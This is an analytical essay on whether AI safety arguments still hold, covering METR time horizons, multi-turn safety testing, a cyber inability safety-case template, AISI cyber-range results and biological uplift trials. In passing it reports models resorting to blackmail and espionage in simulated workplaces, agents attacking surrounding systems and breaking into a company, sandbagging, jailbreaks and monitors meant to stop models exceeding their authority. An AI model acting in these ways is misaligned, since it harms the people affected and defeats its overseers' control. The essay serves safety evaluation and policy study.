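A time horizon measures whether a model finishes a task, not how. Some people doubted that language models plan because they produce text one word at a time. To check this, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). Before the model wrote the first word of the second line, internal features representing possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", were already active. When the researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted the feature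 for an unrelated word, it wrote a line leading up to that word.

So the model had chosen how the line would end and written the line to get there. Without the intervention, the early activity might have been a by-product that didn't affect the text. The model planned less than a dozen words ahead, and it was a small model, so the couplet doesn't show that it could run a long project. But the result refutes the general argument that a system producing one word at a time can't look ahead.

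### When the test runs out of hard tasks

METR's test has also begun to fail. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, and METR's confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee reports. David Rein of METR wrote: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May 2026, METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

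The premise lapses here for a different reason than it did with Blocksworld, where o1-preview passed a test that earlier models had failed and so gave direct evidence against it. METR's May measurement neither supports nor refutes the claim that Mythos Preview can't do a task that would take a person a month. Because a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, the developer can't use that claim. The figure "at least 16 hours" reflects the limit of the test suite, though it is easy to misread as the model's limit.

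METR has since extended its task suite. Its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The extension restores some ability to check claims about long tasks, but estimates of how long a task takes are weaker evidence than timed attempts, and METR will need still longer tasks if the trend continues.

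### Safety tests built on single prompts

Many safety tests have a similar problem. In a single-prompt test, the evaluator sends one message, and a person or program grades the model's reply. A post on Anthropic's engineering blog describes this as the main method for earlier language models. It suits a chatbot, which can contribute to harm only through the text of its answers. The test also assumes that a model that refuses a harmful request once will keep refusing it.

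Anthropic criticised this practice in a research paper dated 13 November 2026. According to Business Standard, the paper gives the example of a user who seems to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, but together they prepare for a romance scam. Anthropic recommends having one AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's point that a model may handle the first message well and respond badly by the fifth.

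The assumption is weaker still for an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. An agent can do harm through actions that nobody requested, so there may be no harmful prompt for it to refuse. Anthropic's alignment researchers found models resorting to blackmail and corporate espionage in simulated workplaces, and they now look for such failures by inventing deployments and letting the model act in them over many turns. A model could score perfectly on a test made up of single harmful requests and still fail in these simulated deployments.

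A chatbot's refusal scores may be accurate and still not apply to an agent built on the same model. Anthropic wrote in the November paper that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Developers have started to adapt, and at least one of Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany its models) has separate sections for single-turn and multi-turn tests. But realistic agent tests carry risks, because a model with working tools can act outside the test. Ryan reports that, after incidents of this kind, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access. A developer may therefore have to choose between a safe test and one that resembles the model's actual use.

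### The case for continued scepticism

Several people think that time horizons make models look much more capable than they are. One objection is to the 50% success rate, which few employers would accept from an employee. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. In February 2026 it estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%. In the formula above, the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*β*), so the gap between the two is larger for models whose success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

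The 80% horizon is the better guide for someone deciding whether to hand over work to a model. An inability argument, however, must show that the model would almost never complete the dangerous task. The curve that puts the 80% horizon at about a fourteenth of the 50% horizon also puts the 20% horizon at about fourteen times the 50% horizon, which for Opus 4.6 would be around 200 hours. That number is an extrapolation far outside the range of METR's tasks, but it shows why a low 80% horizon is little reassurance if a system can make many attempts. The sceptics' 80% figure counts for more if the first failed attempt would alert the operators.

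Critics also object that the tasks are tidier than real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, repeats METR's own list of differences: a program can mark every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, rejects human working time as a measure of difficulty. Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes partly supports this objection. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds much shorter horizons in internal OpenAI and Google data on how staff use AI. He says that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

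METR's November results support part of this claim. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One explanation is that reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. The results are good evidence against forecasts that extend METR's trend line to projects lasting years. They are weaker evidence that models can't do harm over many steps, because some harmful projects are also easy to check. For example, a computer can check whether a program is running on a new server.

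*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues more basically that language models don't plan in the strict sense of working out a sequence of actions and verifying that it reaches the goal. But when GPT-4 was paired with a separate program that checked each plan and reported its errors, it solved 82% of the paper's Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds of correction. Even if a model doesn't plan on its own, one can still expect it to finish the job with the help of a checking program. A safety argument based on inability therefore has to cover the whole system, and developers now routinely give models tools that report errors.

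Some narrower claims still hold. ARC's finding is still valid as a statement about the GPT-4 version it tested, as of early 2023. A developer can also say, as of late 2026, that models are unreliable on long, open-ended projects that need judgement, which supports an argument that a model couldn't run a whole research programme without people. The developer would have to name the model, its tools and the success rate that would count as dangerous, and repeat the tests for each new version. It is also still reasonable to warn against trusting a model's plans without checking them, but that is a reason for caution about deploying agents. The general premise that language models can't pursue a goal over many steps doesn't hold, because models now complete such tasks in METR's tests often enough that developers need a different safety argument.

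## The claim that models cannot carry out cyberattacks

People rarely wrote out the argument that models can't plan, but researchers did write out the one about cyberattacks. In November 2024, Arthur Goemans and colleagues from AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI published *Safety case template for frontier AI*. A developer could fill in the template to argue that a model's abilities are too limited to raise the risk of cyberattacks unacceptably. They chose cyberattacks because experts already understood the ways of doing harm fairly well, and inability because it was the simplest argument that a system won't do something. They also warned that some of the template's claims could turn out to be false, and two years later it is possible to check which ones did.

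### From the top claim to a test score

Goemans and colleagues start from the claim that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divide it into claims about conventional and novel attacks. A developer can list conventional attacks because they resemble past ones, but nobody can write a test in advance for novel attacks, which resemble nothing known.

For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models, each with an attacker, a means and a target. In the worked example, a "technical non-expert" uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The AI model gives too much help if it raises that person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" or higher. The developer needs to examine only the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that an AI model that can't help with the easiest attacks is very unlikely to help with harder ones.

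The developer then turns each risk model into proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player exploits a weakness in a small target system to find a hidden string of text. One set of tasks tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them. Each set has a threshold for each skill level, based on how well people at that level do without the model. Evaluators can run the model by itself, run it with a person supervising, or give it to volunteers and measure how much it helps them. If the results stay below the apprentice threshold, the developer concludes that the risk model is no cause for concern.

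The developer promises to watch for novel attacks after release, revise the safety case if they appear, and take the model offline in an emergency.

### What the template takes for granted

The argument needs at least seven things to be true. Goemans and colleagues gave reasons to doubt most of them:

1. The list of risk models includes the easiest ways of doing serious harm. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so a developer may not know about them.
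2. A model that fails the proxy tasks would give an attacker no real help. Evaluators may be tempted to choose tasks that the model does badly on, and skills may combine in ways that separate scores miss.
3. The tests cover the ways people would use the model. Someone with technical skills could build an agent that does more damage than a person chatting with the model.
4. The testers brought out everything the model can do. Attackers may keep better methods to themselves, and a hostile state may have better training data.
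5. The model did not do badly on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024.
6. Monitoring would reveal a novel attack in time, and the developer would respond. The harm could come too quickly, nobody can recall a model whose weights are public, and developers have strong reasons not to withdraw a product.
7. The model really does score below the threshold.

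The template also treats each claim as either true or false. If a developer were 95% sure of each of these seven premises, and the doubts were independent, it would be only about 70% sure that all of them held. Goemans and colleagues suggested that future work attach probabilities to the claims.

AISI endorsed the argument only for systems with "low enough capabilities", and warned that confidence in it should fall as scores approach the threshold. It was already working on separate arguments for more capable systems, including systems that might try to defeat their safeguards.

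### The prediction that inability arguments would fail within a year

In January 2025 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which develops safety tests for AI, told the newsletter Transformer that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". In the same article, *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR said that models were reaching the top of new benchmarks faster and faster.

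AISI's capture-the-flag tasks test the prediction fairly directly, because their difficulty levels (technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert) resemble the template's levels of attacker. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, every current frontier model had fully solved the basic tasks since at least February 2026. No model could complete any expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 73% of them, as AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

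A developer filling in the template for a frontier model in February 2026 would therefore have struggled to claim a score below the apprentice level. The year in Shlegeris's prediction ended in January, so the prediction was about right for cyberattacks.

### From single tasks to whole networks

A capture-the-flag task tests one skill at a time, whereas a real attack combines many steps. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial site. "Zero Energy", the newest and hardest, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research.

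| Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 16 of 32 steps on average, never finished |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | The Last Ones | finished in 3 of 10 attempts, 22 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | The Last Ones | finished in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | Cooling Tower | finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
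| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | never finished |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | finished in all 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | finished in all 12 runs |

The two versions of Mythos Preview came from different points in the same model's training. As AISI noted in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of one model can change the assessment of cyber capability as much as a new release. A safety case that identifies the model only by its product name could become invalid without any announcement.

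AISI also measures a time horizon for cyber tasks, similar to METR's but at 80% success. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did substantially better than either trend predicted. If a developer had used the November estimate to set a safety margin for one year of progress, or one and a half doublings, models improving at the February rate would have used it up in about seven months.

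These estimates are rough because people had timed themselves on only a little over a third of the tasks, and AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text the models could process. Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, disputes that there was a sudden jump. Its report *The AI Security Landscape* describes the latest models as in line with long-term trends and cites a largely accurate forecast of scores on a software engineering benchmark. AISI itself wrote that it couldn't tell whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a new one. The Forum's view is hardly more comforting for an inability argument, because if progress was steady, developers could have worked out in advance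 roughly when the argument would expire.

AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The designers of Zero Energy, unlike those of The Last Ones, had not planted a route for the attacker to find. The models received only an objective and did original security research to reach it. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The range took five months to build, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

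### The objection that nobody was defending the network

Sceptics can reply that no one was defending these networks. AISI said in April that its ranges lacked active defenders and didn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, so it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

Zero Energy answers only part of this objection. It had stronger security controls and automated protection on its machines, but no security team to respond to the intrusion. Help Net Security reports that it was also easier than a real target because AISI had turned off some Windows protections for technical reasons and the network was small, with no real users. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, though still no login details.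 Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results don't show that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

The security company Irregular, which tested GPT-6 Astra in cooperation with OpenAI, found better evidence for the sceptics. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, and Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Astra also barely improved on its predecessor in tests of evasion (52% compared with 51%), which is one of the skills that would matter most against a network that people are monitoring.

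The consultancy Booz Allen tested models on a defended network, and only Claude Mythos gained full control, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*.

The sceptics' objection supports the narrower claim that nobody has yet shown models reliably beating an alert security team. That isn't enough for the template, which requires the model to fail even at the easiest harmful tasks. Many real networks have no such team, and Haigh noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many of them. The narrower claim also depends on the targets' defences, which a developer can't control.

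### How OpenAI changed its classifications

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two levels of dangerous ability. If a model reaches High, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must have such safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. It did so as a precaution and didn't claim to have proved that the model had reached that level. In August OpenAI wrote that it ["cannot rule out"](OpenAI) the Critical level for the forthcoming Astra.

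 On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it placed Astra at that level, about seven months after its first High model.

A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a high-level goal. Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the benchmark's contents had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and turned them into working attacks. This seems to conflict with Irregular's finding, but the two companies may define "hardened" differently.

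The words "cannot rule out" were already enough to end an inability argument for Astra, because the burden of proof lies with the developer.

### Which of the template's premises lapsed

The premise that the model scores below the threshold has most clearly stopped being true, and the argument can't work without it. The template infers safety from failure on the tasks, but it doesn't imply that a model that passes them could cause serious harm.

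The list of risk models also covered only models helping human attackers. Goemans and colleagues left attacks by AI systems acting autonomously to future work because such abilities were still speculative. By December 2026, AISI was observing models complete an attack from a single instruction. The rule that developers need to check only the easiest attacks may still be sound, but it is no use once models can carry out those attacks.

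It is harder to say whether capture-the-flag tasks were ever a good substitute for real attacks. Goemans and colleagues wanted to compare them with experiments with human participants, and conceded that an inability argument is less credible without reliable data from such experiments. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. That measurement matters less, though, if an unskilled person can give a model a goal and let it work.

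Nobody can now show that testers have brought out everything a model can do. Mythos Preview was still improving at the largest computing budget AISI gave it. The Next Web reports that Booz Allen deliberately tested models without supporting software, and that its ranking of them no longer held once a cheap program was added. AISI described its December results as ["a floor, not a ceiling"](#). Goemans and colleagues had suggested cautious thresholds to guard against underestimating models, but these help only while scores are well below them.

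Most of these results are now successes, which a model can't fake, so sandbagging matters only for the remaining failures. A developer citing the hardest Irregular challenges as evidence that Astra lacks the ability would have to show that it was trying to solve them.

The premise about monitoring and response was partly correct. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and paused some training for two weeks, so commercial pressure did not prevent every costly response. But a delay before release costs less than withdrawing a product that customers already use, as the template's emergency plan would require.

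The division into conventional and novel attacks still holds because it is true by definition. But the Astra models devised new techniques during the test, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. Novel attacks may therefore now account for more of the risk, and the template has no tests for them and relies on monitoring.

### What safeguards and restricted access depend on

Chan had described what would come next. Developers would stop arguing that the AI can't do dangerous things, and would argue that it can't do them ["given we're looking at it super hard"]

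, as Transformer reported. OpenAI's case for releasing Astra has this form, and covers both misuse by people and harmful actions the model takes unprompted.

To prevent misuse, OpenAI trains the model to refuse, uses automated classifiers to look for abuse, and sets stricter limits for accounts that seem risky. On OpenAI's set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers may be able to keep trying, though, and if each attempt were independent, ten attempts would give them about a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and the classifiers might stop the attacker first. But the argument that these safeguards prevent misuse depends on the other layers working and on OpenAI's test prompts resembling the ones that attackers will invent. AISI's results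 can't show whether either is true, because AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled.

OpenAI built tests modelled on the July 2026 incident, in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, to see whether Astra would take harmful actions unprompted. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also runs monitors that can stop Astra when it seems to be exceeding its authority. AISI expected arguments from safeguards to rest partly on the model being unable to cause harm intentionally, but OpenAI can't easily claim that about a model at the Critical level. OpenAI has to argue that Astra behaves as well in real use as in the tests, and that the monitors will catch it if it doesn't.

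OpenAI also restricts access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. It planned to offer the model to ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users within days of launch, but to limit those abilities to a small group of testers at first and then expand access for defensive work. This restriction helps only as long as attackers can't get the same abilities elsewhere.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are not far behind. In July 2026 AISI found that one of them, GLM-5.2, got as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. If the same gap applied to GPT-6 Astra, a comparable open-weight model would appear by about April 2027. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, AISI has said that such abilities may reach open-weight models in 2027. Developers can't add refusals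 or monitoring to a model that strangers run on their own computers, so protection would then depend mainly on the targets' own defences. The NCSC has urged organisations to review any cyber-risk assessment made in 2025 or earlier.

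## The claim that models add little to biological weapons knowledge

Capture-the-flag scores gave developers a fairly direct test of whether models could attack computers. Nobody can test as directly whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers instead measure uplift, which is how much better people do on a related task with a model than with the resources they already had, usually the internet. Two studies in early 2024 found little or no uplift, and many people took a safety argument from them:

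1. A chatbot adds to the danger only if it helps people more than the internet does.
2. People did no better with a chatbot than with the internet alone.
3. So chatbots don't add to the danger.

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI stopped relying on step 2 for their most capable models because they no longer had evidence that it was true, although nobody had yet shown that it was false.

### Two studies from early 2024

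*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an exercise at RAND, an American research institute, in which twelve teams of three people played attackers and planned a biological attack in one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a chatbot. The researchers used two chatbots from summer 2023, which they did not name. The teams had seven weeks and could spend at most 80 hours per member. Eight experts in biology and security scored the feasibility of the plans from 1 to 9.

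Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52, a gap that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.64). But twelve teams are too few to estimate the effect precisely. The 95% interval, calculated from the published statistics, runs from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to about 0.8 points better. The low scores were more reassuring than the comparison, since no plan reached the satisfactory range, which starts at 7.

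One chatbot refused so many detailed questions that its teams went back to search engines, so their scores partly reflected its refusals rather than its knowledge. Mouton and colleagues also added three teams with different backgrounds. Two teams with little experience of biology or chatbots came last and third from last. A team of experienced chatbot users came first, but the researchers credited its careful reading of the academic literature. Its plan also skipped a round of scoring that had lowered the other teams' marks. A team's membership seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of the time, but said they had not measured how far beyond, so their study provides no margin of safety for a safety case.

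About a week later, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described a larger trial. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students used the ordinary one. Participants worked alone on five research tasks in a session of up to five hours. Graders scored the answers out of ten without knowing who had used GPT-4.

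GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift". None of the differences was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison when a study makes many. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that.

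The correction reduces false alarms but makes the study more likely to miss real effects. OpenAI, which had designed the study as a prototype "tripwire" for dangerous abilities, pointed out that this is a poor trade-off because missing such an ability may do far more harm than a false alarm.

### How the results became reassurance

A news item, *Study finds GPT-4 no more risky than online search*, described the additional risk as negligible. A forum post was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*. That title kept the word "current", the qualification that mattered most a year later, but described a small and uncertain gain as no effect.

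Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted RAND's summary that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state group. He thought this might overstate the results, because the study's teams only wrote plans. He made the same objection to OpenAI's reference to a mild uplift in creating threats, since its participants only looked for information. He also noted that the same differences could have been statistically significant with many more participants.

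OpenAI and RAND stated the limits of their studies openly, whereas the engineers who reused the Ariane 4 guidance unit could hardly find the assumption they depended on. OpenAI had listed the small sample, the short sessions and GPT-4's lack of tools, and RAND had advised people to keep watching future models. Anyone who cited the studies a year later as evidence about new models had to ignore these caveats.

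### Why Anthropic and OpenAI changed course in 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger protection. One covers models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In early 2025 Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below this threshold not to need stronger protection. In May it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined whether the model needed them, but could no longer rule out that it did.

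Part of the evidence was a new trial that gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The group without Claude scored 25% on average, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 2.53 times.

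| Model | Uplift in the planning trial | Protection at release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.53 times | ASL-2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.70 times | ASL-2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.53 times | ASL-3 |

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, and every participant's plan still contained critical failures. But the group without Claude had scored 25%, with an uncertainty of 13 points either way. If it had scored 22%, the uplift would have been about 2.9 times, above the acceptable limit. Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to the limit to rule out the danger. Its expert testers also reported substantially increased risk in some parts of the process.

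Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found the upper threshold puzzling. It was five times the baseline score of 25%, so a group would have to score 125% to reach it. Anthropic had not published the range of the scale, but if it ends at 100%, the trial could never have shown significant additional risk. It could only have shown that the risk from a model was safely low, or left the question open.

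OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks on its own computer. The company treated the product as High as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its standard for that classification. OpenAI's 2024 study had not covered a product like this, and the company had warned in it that tools such as browsing could make GPT-4 noticeably more useful for the tasks tested.

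### "Cannot rule out" as a rule for retiring a premise

Suppose that the evidence about a model's uplift is consistent with any value between a low estimate *L* and a high estimate *H*, and that uplift becomes dangerous at *d*. Three outcomes are possible:

- If *H* < *d*, the developer has ruled the danger out.
- If *L* ≥ *d*, the developer has shown that the danger is there.
- If *L* < *d* ≤ *H*, the question is open.

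The 2024 studies tested whether the lower bound on a model's uplift was above zero, meaning that researchers could be confident of at least some uplift. They could not be, and people treated the open question as good news. Anthropic's policy instead compares the upper bound with the level of uplift considered dangerous. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that a model needs the higher standard if it has reached a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that it is far enough below. The premise "this model adds little" therefore lapses as soon as the upper bound reaches the dangerous level, possibly long before anyone could prove the premise false. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave the same reasoning in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, saying that the company was not certain the new model was dangerous but had not excluded the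 possibility.

This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a safety case does. A trial with few participants leaves a wide gap between *L* and *H*, which protects the developer when critics have to prove uplift. When the developer has to rule uplift out, the same gap counts against it, so it has a reason to pay for a larger trial. Few had paid for one by mid-2025. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed such a trial only for Anthropic, though it left out older work such as OpenAI's GPT-4 study.

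The rule still leaves much to the company's judgement, because the company chooses *d* and decides how far below it is far enough. On a set of long virology tasks, for example, Anthropic treated scores below 50% as ruling the danger out, scores above 80% as ruling it in, and scores in between as needing more evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% on one task and 63.5% on the other, both in the middle range. Anthropic judged from all the results together that the model didn't meet the threshold, and released it under the ordinary protections. That may well have been right, but someone applying the rule strictly could have decided otherwise.

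Companies can also reverse a precautionary classification. Anthropic reserved the right to return Opus 4 to the lower standard if further study showed it was below the threshold. But this would require evidence that *H* had fallen, and each new model gives the company less reason to spend months studying the old one.

In the meantime, the case for releasing Opus 4 rested on its safeguards, mainly classifiers that block a narrow class of harmful information and stronger protection against theft of the weights. Anthropic wrote that the first version of these safeguards would almost certainly not be perfect. Outside testers had already found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which the company said it could fix.

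### The laboratory trial

All these trials measured what people wrote. The strongest evidence about what novices can do in a laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together represented a longer piece of laboratory work relevant to biosecurity. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. The assessors didn't know who was in which group.

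The main measure was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial provided little information about the difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they observed, they calculated only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

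The researchers then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with access also got further through the intermediate steps, even on tasks they didn't finish more often than people without it.

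The 5.2% and 6.6% figures don't rule out a benefit from models, because the interval allows for more than a doubling of success on a typical task. The participants may also have used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst case.

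The 1.42 estimate and the model's 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive do not prove uplift, and treating them as proof would repeat the mistake of 2024 in the opposite direction. The interval includes 1, which means no effect, and also values below it. The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, so even a firm 1.42 would not mean that novices can now do the whole job.

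The result, including its upper limit of 2.62, also applies only to the models tested, used by those people on tasks of that kind. Participants began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, among others, and got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last weeks. The trial ended in August 2025, and developers had released more capable models by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of 2026 models with novices. The 2025 trial therefore can't show whether current models add a little or a lot.

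The delay is also relevant to whether Anthropic was right to act in May 2025. If it had waited for this evidence, Opus 4 would have been in use for nine months under the weaker protections, and the evidence would still have been inconclusive.

### Does precaution overstate the risk?

Sceptics argue that the companies' tests measure the wrong thing, and Ho and Berg agree with much of this. They found that models had reached or passed expert level on most published biology tests, but that a high score is weak evidence that an amateur could succeed, though a low score is good evidence of low risk. The tests mostly leave out hands-on skill and barely cover access to laboratories and equipment. Ho and Berg concluded that existing evaluations don't provide strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to make biological weapons.

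The historical record also gives the sceptics some support. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years, of which 36 were biological, with a median death toll of zero. In 2024 OpenAI found that dangerous information was already easy to find online, and inferred that attackers were more likely to be held back by a lack of laboratory access and expertise. The low success rates in both groups of the 2025 trial are consistent with that inference. Precaution also has drawbacks, because classifiers sometimes block legitimate scientists.

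Ho and Berg nevertheless thought that Anthropic was largely justified. The tests cover a fair part of the process and their results make the danger plausible, and better tests are expensive and slow. They suggested running physical trials regularly, perhaps every six months, since running them for every release may be impractical.

The sceptics are right that a classification made under this rule is weak evidence of danger, since "High" or "ASL-3" is not a finding that a model can help build weapons. But their objection is a weaker reason to drop the safeguards. It replaces the assumption that models add little knowledge with the assumption that knowledge isn't what stops attackers, and that could also stop being true. OpenAI noted that wider access to laboratory technology, such as labs that run experiments to order, could change the risk considerably. A developer who relies on the practical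 obstacles would also have to recheck them.

### The two thresholds of 2026

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. The lower one, CB-1, covers known kinds of weapon, and the company treats it as reached. The higher one, CB-2, covers novel kinds. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

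This is a claim of actual ability, so it goes further than "cannot rule out". If Anthropic is right, the general statement that models add little to weapons knowledge is false for at least one group of users. Anthropic's claim doesn't settle how much a novice gains, which the 2024 studies and the laboratory trial tried to measure. Well-resourced groups already have much of the equipment and skill that novices lack, so better information may help them more.

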